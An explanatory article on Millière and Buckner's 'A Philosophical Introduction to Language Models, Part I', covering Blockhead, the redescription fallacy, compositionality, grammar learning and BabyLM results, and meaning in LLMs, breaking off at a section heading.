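# Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner's "A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I"

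## The paper, its method and its reception

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I: Continuity With Classic Debates* is a survey paper by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 8 January 2024, when Millière worked at Macquarie University in Sydney and Buckner at the University of Houston. Part of it is a primer on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for philosophers who don't know how they work. The longer part is what Millière and Buckner call an "opinionated survey" of what LLMs mean for older disputes. These include whether a neural network can combine ideas systematically, as a speaker combines words, and whether children need innate grammar to learn a language. Others concern whether a system trained only on text can mean anything by its words, have a model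 of the world those words describe, or add to human culture as well as copy it.

In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière recall that in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared, very few of their fellow philosophers had published anything on language models. Part II of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* followed in May 2024 and takes up newer questions. It asks how to find out what happens inside a model, what changes when engineers add images or tools, whether such systems could be conscious, how corporate secrecy hampers research, and whether LLMs could serve as models of human cognition. Part I often raises questions that call for evidence about a model's internals, and leaves that evidence to Part II.

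### How a language model works

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks, an architecture known as the Transformer. In each block, a mechanism called self-attention computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it, giving more weight to the tokens that matter more. To continue "Paris is the capital of" with "France", the model has to bring information from "Paris" and "capital" into the vector for "of". Many attention heads do this in parallel, and each can specialise in a different kind of relation between tokens. A second layer in the block then transforms each vector separately.

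Finally, the model produces a raw score, or logit, $z_j$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so the model computes $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$. To generate text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

Training starts from random parameters, so the model's first predictions are no better than chance. At each step an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After billions of steps the model can continue almost any text fluently, but this training doesn't favor true or decent continuations over false or vile ones. Developers therefore add further training, often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF,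 people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, a second network learns from the rankings to score answers, and the LLM then learns to produce answers that score well.

After training, a language model's parameters stay fixed, but the model can still pick up a task from its prompt. If the prompt contains a few English sentences with French translations, followed by a new English sentence, the model will translate the new one. Millière and Buckner dwell on this "in-context learning" because earlier critics thought neural networks, unlike people, were bad at learning from a handful of examples.

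### Blockhead as the null hypothesis

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, with a sensible reply stored in advance for every conversation anyone could have with it. It looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Blockhead would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in a typed exchange, but Block argued that it would not be intelligent. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, a view he called psychologism, so good conversation alone does not prove that a system is intelligent.

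Millière and Buckner make "LLMs are Blockheads" their null hypothesis, the dull explanation that stands until evidence overturns it. Animal psychologists have a similar rule, Morgan's Canon: do not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it did. (Conwy Lloyd Morgan's terrier learned to open a gate by happy accidents with the latch, and a visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches.)

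The hypothesis is worth considering because LLMs do memorise. They train on so much text that it may include a test's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A high exam score might therefore come from looking up memorised answers. Part II gives the example of GPT-4, which did much worse on problems from the programming contest Codeforces when they were too old or too recent to have entered its training data. Developers look for contamination by matching strings, which misses simple paraphrases.

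However, LLMs write things nobody has written before. Millière and Buckner make this case more firmly in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a later survey in *Philosophy Compass*, than they did in 2024. They note that LLMs repeat some training text word for word, but also demonstrably produce text absent from their training corpus, and can memorise only a limited amount. Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty tokens. Even if only one in $10^{70}$ of them made sense, that would leave $10^{24}$ to look up, far more than the $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ parameters of the models Part I discusses.

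The literal Blockhead is therefore easy to rule out, and doing so shows rather little. Part I cautiously concludes that getting beyond the Blockhead analogy still depends on learning how the models work inside. In Part II, Millière and Buckner claim to have shown that memorisation alone cannot explain everything LLMs do, and admit that they had offered no account of what does.

By 2026, Millière and Buckner were addressing a stronger opponent, the "sophisticated" sceptic. This sceptic grants that LLMs are not lookup tables but holds that they interpolate, succeeding on cases that resemble their training data and failing where the data offer little support. The sceptic can cite cases where a superficial change of wording makes performance collapse. The position has a weakness, though, because any success will look like interpolation if one may choose the measure of similarity afterwards. Grzankowski,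 Keeling and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty about contaminated tests in *Deflating Deflationism*. If renaming the characters does not make a puzzle new, the sceptic needs to explain how much would have to change.

### Six kinds of evidence

Part I sorts the available evidence that could refute the null hypothesis into six kinds. The last column of the table below adds a distinction that Millière and Buckner draw in 2026 between a model's properties before and after training.

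| Kind of evidence | What it amounts to for an LLM | Before or after training |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The Transformer | Before |
| Learning objective | Next-token prediction | Before |
| Model size | $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ adjustable parameters | Before |
| Training data | Text on the scale of the internet | Before |
| Behaviour | Benchmark scores and purpose-built experiments | After |
| Representations and computations | Results of probing and intervention (reading a network's internal states, and altering them) | After |

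Millière and Buckner's main methodological claim is that the facts in the first four rows are often not enough to settle a philosophical dispute about LLMs. Two networks with the same design and objective can have quite different abilities, because these depend on the parameters that training produces. They accept that such facts can matter. In the 2026 survey, for example, they say that complexity theory can prove that a given architecture cannot solve some problems, at least without modifications or special ways of running it.

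Behaviour is better evidence, but it is also hard to interpret. Millière and Buckner borrow Noam Chomsky's distinction between performance, which is what a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability the task is supposed to reveal. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 stories in which a character holds a false belief, a standard test of whether children grasp other people's minds, and reported scores like those of nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the false belief in place, and the scores dropped sharply. Millière and Buckner argue in Part II that even passing every variation would not settle whether a model has the underlying ability, because the test is valid for children given assumptions about how children solve it, and those assumptions may not hold for an LLM.

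A system can also fail at a task despite having the underlying competence. Linguists have long excused slips of the tongue as failures of memory or attention that leave a speaker's knowledge of grammar intact, and machines may deserve similar allowances. LLMs used to be notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues liken this failure to a perceptual limitation, since the model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Each such excuse needs independent support, because otherwise any claim of competence could be defended against any failure.

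### The redescription fallacy

Many sceptics never get as far as the evidence. An LLM, they say, only does statistics, or only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next token, so it cannot reason or understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. As an argument it runs:

1. Everything the system does consists of operations of kind D.
2. So the system cannot have (or serve as a model of) the capacity φ.

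The first line may be true, but the second follows only with a further premise, that nothing built entirely from operations of kind D could implement φ. A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. Millière and Buckner's more pointed example is the brain, which can be described as a collection of neurons firing. If the inference worked without that premise, it would also show that humans don't think.

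The charge rules out only that bare inference. It does not show that LLMs have any mental capacity, just as the fact that some collections of hammers and strings produce harmony does not show that all of them do. A sceptic can still legitimately supply the missing premise and argue for it, either with a mathematical proof about what an architecture can compute or with a philosophical account of what φ requires. A sceptic can also examine a trained model and show that it lacks the organisation φ needs.

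In 2026 Millière and Buckner stated the fallacy more narrowly, as the step from "pretrained to predict tokens" to "does nothing but predict tokens". They found two mistakes in it. The first is to overlook the later training that gives a model new objectives. The second is to confuse the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. The second is more important, because if the first were the only one, the sceptic would still be right about every model before RLHF.

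Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reach a similar verdict by drawing on biology. Their preprint does not cite Part I, but Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey refers readers to it as a treatment of the fallacy. The preprint's first argument concerns function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it is now a toy because its makers reworked it as one, with colours and moulds, after children took to it. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company designed it to displace water and has barely changed it since, so on this view it is still a water displacer. An LLM after RLHF is like Play-Doh, because developers have reworked it to answer questions and give advice. By the same test, a model without that extra training is more like WD-40, however well it answers. The argument shows only what LLMs are for, and the three philosophers deliberately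 leave aside whether LLMs understand the questions.

Millière and Buckner's second argument is about explanation, and it does apply to models without RLHF. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first can answer questions about no-hitters but can't help with baking. They compare the "just next token" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. Biologists found that this left too much out, because genes work only within organised genomes and organisms, which selection also shapes. An LLM likewise produces text one token at a time, but what it has learned includes the structure of sentences and paragraphs. They add that a simple learner which reinforces successful responses follows the same dynamics as a population under selection.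 That parallel fits RLHF better than pretraining, which corrects predictions against a known answer.

*Deflating Deflationism*, which shares one author with that paper and does not cite Part I either, makes the case most carefully. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that "it only predicts tokens" makes talk of reasoning superfluous only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the token explanation is the better one. Usually they do not compete. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a logic exercise. Where they do compete, the token explanation is simpler but fits any output, so it predicts nothing in particular. They concede an exception for reports of conscious experience. A model trained on countless human reports of this kind can produce them without having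 such experience, so the deflationary explanation does compete there.

*Deflating Deflationism* holds that it is reasonable by default to ascribe a mind to anything that converses coherently, unless there is some defeater. Part I starts from the opposite default. Blockhead is the obvious reason to prefer Part I's default, since it would converse coherently for as long as anyone liked. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticize the same habit of dismissal, which they call "Justaism". They complain that people who call LLMs "just" this or that seldom specify which critical capacity is missing.

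### An argument with the missing premise

Some critics supply the kind of general claim about φ that the bare inference lacks. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Their second premise is the general claim that thinkers are by nature rational. Together the premises entail that ChatGPT does not think.

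The first premise is the more doubtful. As Millière and Buckner reconstruct it, ChatGPT could at best draw conclusions about bananas from premises about the word "bananas" and its statistics, and such premises are poor evidence about fruit. They reply that an LLM may come to have internal states that represent the world beyond language, in which case its premises need not be only about words. They also note that even if the argument works, it allows that an LLM can think about words. One could add that human evidence about bananas arrives as activity in the retina, and nobody concludes that people reason from premises about their retinas. Describing a model's evidence as statistics may therefore be just a redescription, unless there is a separate reason to think that the model represents only statistics.

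In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) hold that Stoljar and Zhang's argument fails and leaves open a possibility that Stoljar and Zhang did not want: that LLMs think, but only by association, in a way that is neither rational nor irrational. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) give a second argument of principle in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They maintain that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions. Neither this argument nor Stoljar and Zhang's commits the redescription fallacy simply by being an argument of principle.

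### Reception and the 2026 survey

Both parts are dated 2024, so a citation to "Millière and Buckner (2024)" can be ambiguous. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites them for a detailed comparison of LLMs with Blockhead, which is Part I's subject, and then argues that research on the inner workings of LLMs increasingly provides evidence against the deflationary picture. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, include them in a list of works on whether LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions, without saying which part they mean or discussing either. These citations use the survey as a reference work. Disagreement has mostly been with positions the survey describes or defends, and much less with the survey itself.

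The sharpest criticism that names its target is of the later article, the 2026 survey. In *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, Carchidi objects that the survey opens with Descartes, who thought no machine could respond aptly to whatever was said to it, and then ignores the Cartesian tradition. He also thinks LLMs raise no new questions about the mind and only give people new motives for asking old ones. This second objection would be less damaging to Part I than he might expect, since its subtitle is "Continuity With Classic Debates".

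The journal accepted *The Philosophy of Language Models* on 18 May 2026 and later published it. By then Millière had moved to Oxford and Buckner to the University of Florida. They cite Part II in the new paper but not Part I, and do not present it as the published version of either. They return to grammar, compositionality, meaning and world models, drawing on two more years of experiments. They give Blockhead, which framed the whole of Part I, a single paragraph and drop cultural learning as a topic. In their place, they add sections on belief and other attitudes, reasoning, and agency and consciousness.

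## Compositionality and the learning of grammar

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Philosophers call this feature of language systematicity. Language is also productive, meaning that speakers can produce and understand a practically unlimited number of new sentences from a finite stock of words and rules. The usual explanation of both features is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Many philosophers think that thought is systematic and productive too. Some explain this with the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking operates on discrete mental symbols combined by rules.

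In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned these features into a dilemma for anyone who models the mind with neural networks. A symbolic program that can build LOVES(JERRY, PAUL) can build LOVES(PAUL, JERRY) by the same rule, so systematicity follows from its design. A neural network spreads information across many units and adjusts its connections to fit its data. That design doesn't guarantee that a network that can handle one of these sentences can handle the other, so networks might fail to explain systematicity and productivity. If a network did explain them, Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, it would do so only by implementing a symbolic system. The network would then be like the circuitry that runs a computer program, and psychologists would still need the program to explain thought. Unlike people who commit the redescription fallacy, Fodor and Pylyshyn specified what networks are supposed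 to lack.

### Testing for new combinations

It is hard to tell whether an LLM's fluency with new sentences shows compositional ability, because contamination is a problem here too. The LLM may have met the same constructions in training. To avoid this, researchers train networks from scratch on small artificial languages and control exactly which combinations appear.

The best-known example is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018. It pairs commands with sequences of actions, so that "jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP. In one version of the test, the training set contains "walk", "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations, but "jump" appears only on its own. The network is then tested on "jump twice". A lookup table would fail because it has no entry for that command. To succeed, the network has to treat "twice" as applying to whichever verb comes before it, and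 "jump" as a verb like "walk". Training does not force it to do so, because it could fit every training example while treating "jump" as a command that never combines with other words. Other versions require longer action sequences than any in the training set.

Early networks did much worse on the held-out commands than on the training commands. Many Transformers have since reached good or perfect scores, often because researchers changed the architecture or added training examples that make the language's structure clearer. These successes are weaker evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument than they seem, because an engineer who adds the right bias by hand supplies part of the systematicity that the network was supposed to acquire.

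In an experiment published in 2023, Lake and Baroni kept the standard Transformer architecture but changed the tasks it was trained on. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, gives the network a long series of randomly generated mini-languages, with a few worked examples of each. For instance, the network might be shown that "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "dax fep" means RED RED RED, and then be tested on "wif fep", which means GREEN GREEN GREEN. In the next language "fep" may mean something else, so memorising its meaning doesn't help, and the network has to get better at working out a language from examples.

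Lake and Baroni also compared the trained network with people on new instructions. Millière and Buckner report that the network matched human accuracy and made the kinds of mistakes that people make, including departures from perfect systematicity. A defender of symbolic rules can attribute the human mistakes to lapses in performance. Without that explanation, the mistakes are awkward for the classical view, which was meant to explain why human thought is systematic.

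### Composing without symbols

A network that passes such tests may simply have learned to implement a language of thought, which is the other half of the dilemma. Millière and Buckner argue in Part I that there is a third option, in which the network combines parts into wholes without using discrete symbols.

Here they draw on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whose tensor products give a simple illustration of how this could work. Let $\mathbf{j}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ be vectors for Jerry and Paul, and let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be vectors for the roles of lover and beloved. The product $\mathbf{j} \otimes \mathbf{a}$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The two sentences then become

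$$\mathbf{j} \otimes \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{p} \otimes \mathbf{b} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbf{p} \otimes \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{j} \otimes \mathbf{b}.$$

The two sums combine the same name and role vectors but are different vectors. If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles, multiplying the first sum by $\mathbf{a}$ gives exactly $\mathbf{j}$, so the network can recover who does the loving. Yet each number in the sum generally mixes contributions from both names, and no separate part of the sum is a symbol for Jerry.

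Smolensky and colleagues also defend the continuity principle, which holds that a theory of cognition should use real numbers that can vary smoothly to describe how a system encodes and processes information. Continuity lets a network apply what it learns about one word to words with nearby vectors. It also lets a network approximate a solution where a symbolic system would have to search an enormous number of discrete possibilities. Finally, it lets a learning algorithm adjust the encodings, along with the rest of the network, to suit the task.

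Fodor thinks such a system lacks something essential, because the parts of a thought must have their own meanings and those same parts must play the causal role in thinking. In a neural network, individual activation values play that role, and the meaningful vectors may be only patterns that a theorist finds in them. Millière and Buckner reply that many connectionists see this as an advantage, because the classical picture is probably too rigid to fit human thought.

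We can't tell from behaviour whether a network has learned a language of thought or works as Smolensky proposed, since both would output JUMP JUMP. Looking inside the network helps only if the two sides agree on what would count as a language of thought, and they don't. On a loose enough definition, anything that reliably recovers Jerry from a sum of vectors would qualify, and Smolensky's alternative would be just the implementation that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted.

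### Objections and evidence from inside networks

Some critics deny that Lake and Baroni's network is systematic. Millière and Buckner cite Goodale and Mascarenhas (2023) and Woydt and colleagues (2025), who found that it fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned. Its success also depends on arbitrary details, such as which label goes with which meaning, and it cannot go beyond limits set by its training tasks, such as a maximum number of repetitions. These failures are harder to excuse as human-like than the earlier mistakes, since a person who understands how to do something three times can normally do it four times.

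A similar gap appears in other tests. Standard Transformers are nearly perfect at lexical generalisation, or putting a known word into a familiar structure, but have failed almost completely at structural generalisation, where the structure is new. For example, a network may see phrases such as "on the table" attached only to objects during training, and then have to attach one to a subject. ReCOGS, a revision of the COGS benchmark, attributes some of this failure to the test. Models tested on COGS must give the meaning of a sentence in a logical notation, and incidental features of that notation tie a structure to its position in the sentence. When researchers changed the notation without changing the meanings, standard Transformers improved significantly. Near-total failure is therefore poor evidence of inability, though an improved score may still be far from the mastery that classical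 rules would guarantee.

Evidence from inside networks is more favourable to connectionists. A rule such as "do X twice" contains a variable, and following it means binding X to "jump" in one case and "walk" in another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a Transformer on small symbolic programs to see whether it would learn to bind variables. If a program sets a to 5, then b to a, then c to b, finding the value of c means following the chain back to 5. They altered the network's internal states, checked its answers, and found that it had learned to use its vectors as a kind of addressable memory. Attention heads passed information along the chain in the same way whatever the variables and values were. The network relied on shortcuts tied to particular content early in training and learned the general method later.

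This is strong evidence that a standard Transformer can learn variable binding from examples alone, though only in a network trained on toy programs. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found a related mechanism in ordinary LLMs, which link an object to its attributes by adding a shared "binding ID" vector to both. In another study that Millière and Buckner cite, an LLM had a general circuit for solving syllogisms, but its knowledge of the world could override the circuit when a valid conclusion was false. This interference, which also occurs in people, would not affect a purely formal rule.

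### Two claims about learning grammar

Chomsky argued in the 1950s that statistics could not supply the rules for combining words. He pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, but that a statistical model might rate both as equally unlike English.

Millière and Buckner separate two claims that linguists in Chomsky's tradition sometimes conflate. The in-principle claim is that no amount of exposure to language would be enough to learn grammar without some built-in knowledge of it. The developmental claim is that the speech children actually hear is not enough, so they must be born with such knowledge.

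Defenders of the in-principle claim have often relied on a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Suppose a learner hears only correct sentences from a language that could be either a particular infinite set of sentences or any finite subset of it. A learner that always guesses the set of sentences heard so far will never arrive at the infinite language. But if it ever guesses the infinite language when the true one is finite, no further sentence will reveal the mistake. So no strategy is guaranteed to work. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that the theorem concerns one formal model of learning whose assumptions are very unlikely to hold for real learners.

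LLMs challenge the in-principle claim more directly, because they start without any grammar and learn to write grammatical prose. Controlled tests suggest that they do more than match neighbouring words. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" correctly has to give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent, and these models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. Transformers are not blank slates, since their design favours some generalisations over others, but it includes no rules of grammar.

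The developmental claim rests on the poverty of the stimulus. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, one moves "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simple cases like this might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is". That rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children reliably settle on the correct rule, which moves the "is" of the main clause, without needing correction. Nativists infer that something innate guides them to it.

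LLMs do not directly threaten this argument, because their training data is very different from what children learn from. According to Millière, LLMs learn from four to five orders of magnitude more data than children do. They also learn from written text and computer code, whereas children hear speech from people who respond to them in a shared setting. Smaller models trained on more realistic data could bear on the argument. If such a model learned a rule from less information than a child has, this would show that the child's information is enough for some learner without innate grammar. Failure would be weaker evidence, because the fault might lie in the model rather than the data.

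### Piantadosi's conclusion and its critics

Steven Piantadosi (2023) draws a much stronger conclusion than Millière and Buckner. He holds that the success of LLMs undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" in generative linguistics. Millière calls the claim that LLMs refute Chomsky's approach "somewhat premature".

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) use neural networks to defend the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They tested the networks on rare constructions such as the parasitic gap in "Which paper did you file without reading?", where "which paper" is the object of both "file" and "reading". Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that networks trained on about ten million words of conversation with children scored barely above chance. Yedetore and colleagues (2023) had already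 found that networks given the same kind of training did not learn the correct rule for yes/no questions.

These results suggest that a standard network could not learn all of English grammar from what a small child hears. They do not show whether the networks fall short because they lack innate grammar, a more general bias, or the non-linguistic information that children have. Millière's review also includes cases where small models succeed. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every instance of an odd English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a corpus of 100 million words. Their models still learned to accept it, probably from related constructions that were more common.

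Chomsky and others have also objected that language models learn impossible languages, which no child could acquire, as easily as real ones. If so, the models' success would provide no evidence about human learners in particular. Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested this by training GPT-2 models on English and on versions of it with scrambled word order. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently and did worst when the scrambling followed no fixed rule.

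### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is meant to close the gap between the amount of language that models and children learn from. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers chose the larger limit because children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by adolescence. The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ as little as possible. A model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.50.

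In Part I, Millière and Buckner write that winning entries from the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words on a standard syntax benchmark. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers' report, give these scores:

| Model | Training text | Training task | BLiMP | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | Next token | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
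| RoBERTa | About 30 billion words | Filling in blanks | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 100 million words | Filling in blanks | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Boot-BERT (runner-up) | 100 million words | Filling in blanks | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| OPT-125M (organisers' baseline) | 100 million words | Next token | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

Part I's description is only just accurate. The winner beat Llama 2 by a single point on BLiMP and scored below RoBERTa, which had trained on far less text than Llama 2. The winner had a clearer lead on MSGS, which trains a model on labels that fit both a grammatical property and a superficial one, such as whether "the" appears, and then tests which property the model generalises from. A score of 1 means the model always uses the grammatical property, and −1 means it always uses the superficial one.

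The winner also had advantages that Part I leaves out. It went through its text more than 450 times, or about 45 billion words counting repeats, and Warstadt and colleagues say that such training is not cognitively plausible. Only 5% of the text was child-directed speech, while 31% came from film subtitles and 25% from Wikipedia. ELC-BERT also learned by filling in blanks with the words on both sides in view, which neither a listener nor a next-token predictor can do. The result is good evidence that 100 million words contain enough information to learn most of what BLiMP tests, but much weaker evidence that a child could extract that information. In a paper for cognitive scientists, Wilcox and other organisers (2025) likewise conclude that the models learned robust generalisations but not yet by cognitively plausible means.

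After the first round, the organisers thought human-level results were likely within a few years. The best entry scored about 3% below humans on BLiMP, although that human score reflects individual raters, whose pooled judgements reach 0.96. GPT-BERT, which won the second round, scored 0.86 when trained on 100 million words and 0.81 when trained on 10 million. In September 2026 it was still the best of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed. The 10-million-word track is arguably the fairer comparison with children, who have adult-like syntax by about five. By that age they have heard between 10 and 35 million words at the rate the organisers estimate, though Bazin and colleagues put the figure nearer 50 million.

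Models do worse on the constructions that nativists argue about. On PoSH-Bench, a test built around these constructions, Bazin and colleagues report a score of 0.65 for a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words. Such models hardly beat chance on forming questions, and increasing the training data from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM neither refutes the poverty of the stimulus argument nor shows that innate grammar is necessary.

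Bazin and colleagues also argue that training these models on speech to children should make a difference if the models learn as children do, but they find no consistent effect. The evidence is mixed, however. Millière describes an experiment by Mueller and Linzen (2023) in which five million words of child-directed speech gave models a stronger preference for grammatical rules than up to a billion words of more complex text did.

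In the third round, in 2025, the organisers limited how often a model could see the same text. Entrants in the 100-million-word track could show a model at most a billion words, counting repeats, which allows about ten passes through the text (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The winning systems included a diffusion model and one that learned by interacting with a larger teacher model. The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). In September, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper by a participant, reported that the best score posted by then for any of the track's three languages was 80.75%, on English BLiMP.

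### The 2026 position

By 2026, Millière and Buckner were more confident about compositionality. In Part I, they had offered benchmark results as tentative evidence that networks may not need built-in rules. Two years later, they cited research on how networks work internally and concluded that Transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with a hidden compositional structure. They still leave open whether this amounts to a language of thought. They think the dispute over Lake and Baroni's network depends on whether a theory should capture the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbolic system or the less systematic performance of real people.

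Millière and Buckner still hold that LLMs cast doubt on the in-principle claim about grammar but do not directly challenge the poverty of the stimulus argument. They add that it remains open how many of the more abstract rules of syntax LLMs learn, such as the limits on which parts of a sentence one can ask about. Instead of BabyLM scores, they now cite experiments that control a small model's training data, such as Leong and Linzen's (2024) study of how a learner could discover, without being told, that "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is wrong. Leong and Linzen varied how often verbs appeared in the passive and showed that a verb's relative frequency in active and passive sentences affected what the models accepted but could not fully explain their judgements.

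## Meaning, reference and the intention to communicate

A model could learn all of English grammar and still mean nothing by the sentences it writes. Many critics think this is true of LLMs trained only on text, and call them "stochastic parrots". Millière and Buckner distinguish three criticisms that people make with this slogan.

One is about learning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model sees only linguistic form, whereas meaning is the relation between that form and what speakers intend to communicate. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. (A current LLM would probably answer sensibly, since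 people have written plenty about bears. That doesn't refute Bender and Koller, whose claim is about meaning and not about useful answers.)

Another criticism is the grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 for older, symbolic AI programs. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up characters forever and find only more characters. Nothing in the dictionary connects them to things in the world. The symbols in a program likewise seem to have no meaning except what people read into them. LLMs compute with vectors instead of symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for vectors.

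The remaining criticism draws on Paul Grice's distinction between what a sentence means in a language and what a speaker means by uttering it. On his account, speakers mean something when they intend to produce an effect in an audience partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Critics doubt that a system built to predict tokens has any such intentions. Solving the grounding problem wouldn't answer this criticism, because a frog can have brain states about flies without intending to tell anyone about them.

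### Semantic competence

Millière and Buckner avoid the word "understanding" because researchers don't agree on what it covers, and some think it requires consciousness. They ask instead about semantic competence, the ability to use and interpret the meanings of expressions. Following the philosopher Diego Marconi, they divide it into an inferential side, which relates words to other words, and a referential side, which relates words to things. Saying that a hammer is a tool for driving nails shows inferential competence, and fetching the hammer when asked shows referential competence. Many people have only inferential competence with the word "beech", since they know that a beech is a tree but couldn't find one in a wood.

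LLMs clearly behave as if they had inferential competence, since they define, paraphrase and translate well. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that this behaviour reflects a real grasp of much of what words mean. They rely on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of other concepts. A term can be meaningful without referring to anything, as "perpetual motion machine" is. Text contains much evidence about how concepts are related, so a model could learn these relations from it. Piantadosi and Hill look for them in the geometry of a model's vectors. Even the vectors of much simpler models match people's ratings of how concepts are related.

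Millière and Buckner doubt that similarity between vectors amounts to a conceptual role, which traditionally includes the inferences a concept supports. The usual measure of similarity shows why one might share the doubt:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Swapping $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ doesn't change their similarity score, but inference has a direction. "It is a robin" implies "it is a bird", but not vice versa. "Hot" and "cold" also tend to have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, although each excludes the other. A defender can reply that an LLM does much more with its vectors than compare them, and that it gets the robin inference right. But then the conceptual role lies in the model's whole computation, and similarity scores are not evidence for it.

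By 2026 Millière and Buckner had added some older objections. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, a change anywhere in the network of concepts could change every meaning in it. Ned Block's version of the theory also required conceptual roles to connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

Logical words are the best case for the theory, since "and" doesn't refer to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that an LLM may be able to mean "and" just by learning how it relates to other expressions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree, arguing that an electrical gate that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure as "and", yet nobody thinks the gate expresses a thought. They conclude that an LLM's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already mean something.

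### Borrowing reference from human speakers

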